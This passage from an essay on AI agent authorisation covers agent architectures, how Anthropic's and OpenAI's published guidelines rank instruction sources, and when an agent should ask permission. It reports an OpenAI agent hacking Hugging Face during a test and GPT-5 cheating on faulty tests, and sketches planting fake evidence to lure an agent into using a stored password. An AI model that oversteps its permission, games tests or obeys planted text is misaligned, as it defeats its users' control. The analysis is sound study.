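Google's RT-2 (2023) replaced SayCan's two separate scores with a single model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there are no such scores to inspect. Google's AutoRT (2024) came closer to checking whether a task was permitted. A language model proposed tasks for robots in office buildings, and a further step rejected any that the robots couldn't do or that broke written rules, such as a rule against handling sharp objects. These rules could exclude a task however useful and easy it was, but a general list of rules can't show whether a particular person has given permission.

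### Affordances, intentions and obligations in earlier designs

Researchers separated some of these questions before language models could run tools. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, algorithms usually assume that every action is always available. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory in which an agent considers only its affordances, the actions that its situation makes possible. An agent with 50 actions that plans three steps ahead has 125,000 sequences to compare. If only five actions are possible at each step, it has 125. The agent can also learn to predict the effects of its actions more accurately, because it has fewer to learn.

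This kind of filter would stop Maya's agent from trying to edit files that don't exist. It would leave the password on the list, since the agent can log in with it. A shorter list makes planning faster, but the options left on it may not be worth doing or permitted.

The belief-desire-intention model separates what an agent might pursue from what it has decided to pursue. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes beliefs as what the agent takes to be true and desires as the states of the world it aims for. Desires may conflict, but intentions, which are the desires the agent has adopted, must be consistent. One function generates options and another filters them, adopting as intentions only those that look achievable. The agent can therefore consider an option without being committed to it, but the filter doesn't check whether anyone has authorised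 the option.

In 2001 Jan Broersen and colleagues proposed the BOID architecture, which adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component has its own rules, and the designer decides which rules prevail when they conflict. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) explains that these priorities define different types of agent. A "social" agent puts obligations above desires, while a "simple-minded" one puts its existing intentions above both.

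Suppose Maya's agent has a desire to finish quickly and an obligation not to use passwords that nobody has given it. A social agent ranks obligations above desires, so it would leave the password alone. But if it had already formed the intention to log in when it learned of the obligation, and it were also simple-minded, it would log in anyway, because a simple-minded agent ranks intentions above obligations. Being social doesn't determine how an agent ranks obligations against intentions. A designer who wants Maya to be able to stop the agent partway through a plan therefore has to rank obligations above intentions too.

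BOID makes conflicts like this explicit, which is an advantage over a single score. But someone still has to tell the agent which obligations it has. A language model receives most of its instructions as text, and the same text may contain emails and web pages written by strangers, so it needs a way to tell whose words can create an obligation.

### Whose instructions count

Developers of current models deal with this by ranking the sources of instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and calls these sources "principals". They are Anthropic, operators who build products with Claude, and the people who use those products. Anthropic usually gets the most trust and users the least, but the ranking isn't strict. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude does for a user but can't turn it against the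 user's basic interests.

Claude should treat an operator rather like an employer and may follow a reasonable instruction even if the operator doesn't explain it. An airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so customers don't take its comments as a forecast of delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it.

Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not simply follow them. Likewise, the note beside Maya's password is evidence that somebody wanted AI agents to use the password, but it doesn't authorise Maya's agent to do so. If the agent hands part of the job to a second copy of itself, it should treat that copy's reply as information too.

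An agent can believe a source without obeying it. Anthropic says that Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. So if a testing tool reports that a function is broken, Maya's agent should believe it. If the report also contains the instruction "log in to the live system to continue", the tool's accuracy gives that instruction no authority.

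The sender of a message can also claim authority they don't have. Claude should be suspicious of unverified messages said to be from Anthropic, but it can be less wary if such a message asks for more caution. For example, if an unverified message tells Claude not to swear, Claude can comply without knowing who sent it, because it would follow the same request from an ordinary user.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar ranking, which it calls a chain of command. By default, it gives no authority to instructions in quoted text, attachments or tool outputs. The company published a new version on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model's work within whatever room is left. The blogger thezvi compares the two versions in *OpenAI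 Updates Its Model Spec* and finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

The new version covers authorisation in more detail. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of ChatGPT booking a business trip to London. Before it starts, ChatGPT has to propose limits, including a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user lets ChatGPT pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking. ChatGPT must still stop if something is wrong with the bank details, so the permission doesn't cover every invoice that fits the description.

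In a third example, a user gives ChatGPT a vague instruction to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have more than one reason for their answer and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That complaint seems to apply here, since inventing a death would be a lie even if the user had authorised it. The case would be harder if the airline offered to waive the fee for joining its loyalty scheme. Joining would be honest and would save $150, but the user might not want the emails, and "by any means" doesn't clearly cover it.

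### How well models follow the rules

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents say they should. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. It also mentions the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test earlier in 2026.

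Independent tests have found that models often fail to follow the stated ranking of their instructions. A 2025 test called IHEval gave models conflicting instructions of different rank, and the best openly available model resolved the conflict correctly only 48 per cent of the time. Newer models probably do better, but the wording of an instruction can still matter a great deal. For example, GPT-5 almost never cheated on faulty programming tests once its instructions told it to stop and explain the problem.

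*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, published in March 2026. The tests are older than the October version of the Model Spec, so they can't measure how models handle its new examples. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, so the tests likely reflect what the company meant, but a misunderstanding about what users want could affect both.

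An overall score can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, ten of which the agent can finish only by doing something unauthorised. An agent that never stops to ask would score 90 per cent, even though it exceeded its permission in all ten of those tasks. An agent that always stops would never exceed its permission, but it would score 10 per cent and be useless. A good test would therefore report separately how often an agent exceeds its permission and how often it stops unnecessarily.

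### The cost of waiting for permission

An agent that needed explicit permission for every step would be a poor assistant. If Maya's repair takes 200 steps and she spends 30 seconds approving each one, she loses an hour and 40 minutes. She would probably stop reading the requests well before the end, and might approve the one that mattered without noticing. Asking someone to do a job normally authorises the ordinary steps involved, such as reading the program and running tests. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid checking in more than necessary on simple tasks, and says an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

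It is possible to work out roughly when a question is worth asking. Let p be the probability that the user would approve of a step, b the benefit if she would, h the harm if she wouldn't, and c the cost of asking. If she always answers in time, then:

- Acting without asking is worth pb − (1 − p)h
- Asking first is worth pb − c

Acting without asking is better when (1 − p)h is less than c, where p is the probability that the user would approve, h is the harm if she would not, and c is the time a question would take her. Suppose a question takes Maya five minutes, and there is a 95 per cent chance that she would approve of the agent renaming a confusing file in the test copy. If she disapproved, undoing it would take her two minutes. The expected harm is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 minutes, so the agent should rename the file without asking. If it is equally confident that she would approve of deleting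 some old test records, but recreating them would take her 2,000 minutes, the expected harm is 100 minutes and it should ask.

The formula applies only to steps that plausibly fall within the job. A house-sitter who is sure that the owner would lend her his car still has to ring him before taking it, because he hasn't agreed. The formula also depends on the agent's own estimate of p. If the agent wrongly estimates a 99.9 per cent chance that the deletion would be approved, the expected harm appears to be only two minutes, and the agent deletes the records without asking. An overconfident agent therefore asks too few questions where a mistake would do serious harm. A fixed limit, like the $4,000 budget for the London trip, still works when the agent's estimate is wrong.

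Asking too often can also mean that the agent has misunderstood an instruction. In a Model Spec example reported by Clubic, a user has told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate dessert, ChatGPT should check once and then order it if he confirms. If he asks for cupcakes for his child's class, ChatGPT should order them without asking, because his instruction was about his own impulses.

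The case for initiative is strongest in an emergency. Suppose Maya is on an overnight flight when the agent discovers that the live shop is double-charging 300 customers an hour. By the time she lands eight hours later, it will have double-charged 2,400 customers, and some will have overdrawn their bank accounts. The agent could use the password to close the checkout, which Maya could reopen with one click. On Singer's principle, anyone who can prevent serious harm with so little sacrifice ought to do it. Most people would forgive an employee who used the password for this, and might well blame one who watched the charges mount all night.

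The two documents allow a model considerable initiative in what it tells people. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want, and to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, though not necessarily to fix them. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the operator has said. Under the Model Spec, according to thezvi, the model should check with the user when a new opportunity comes up that the user might want. Infobae gives an example of initiative in the work itself. When comparing job offers, the model can use a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

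Anthropic and OpenAI are both much more cautious about actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic holds these to a higher standard than actions Claude takes on instruction, just as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into a bad investment unasked is more to blame than one who was told to. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions also limit what Claude itself does and don't require it to prevent the same harms elsewhere. Claude must not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's attack with biological weapons, and Anthropic accepts that this has unattractive implications. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The October version of the Model Spec does let users explicitly override how the model controls side effects, which thezvi notes is now a "user-level"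 principle.

So while Maya is away, the agent should message her and anyone else she has named as a contact, and keep repairing the test copy. None of these provisions clearly allows it to use the password. If the agent is right about the charges, holding back seems to let a lot of harm continue. But many copies of the same model may be facing what looks like the same emergency, and Anthropic suggests treating Claude's responses as policies by imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. Suppose 1,000 agents each conclude that a shop is charging customers twice, and 900 are right. If they all use the passwords they have found, they protect the customers of 900 shops and close 100 others for the night by mistake.

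On those figures, acting looks better, but they would change once people knew that agents made an exception for emergencies. Anyone who wanted an agent to use a stored password could plant a false record of double charges where the agent would find it. Maya can avoid most of this problem by deciding in advance what the agent may do while she is away. If she gives it a switch that only closes the checkout, it can stop the double charges within minutes. Someone who tricks it with a false record could then close her shop for a night but couldn't get into her customers' accounts.
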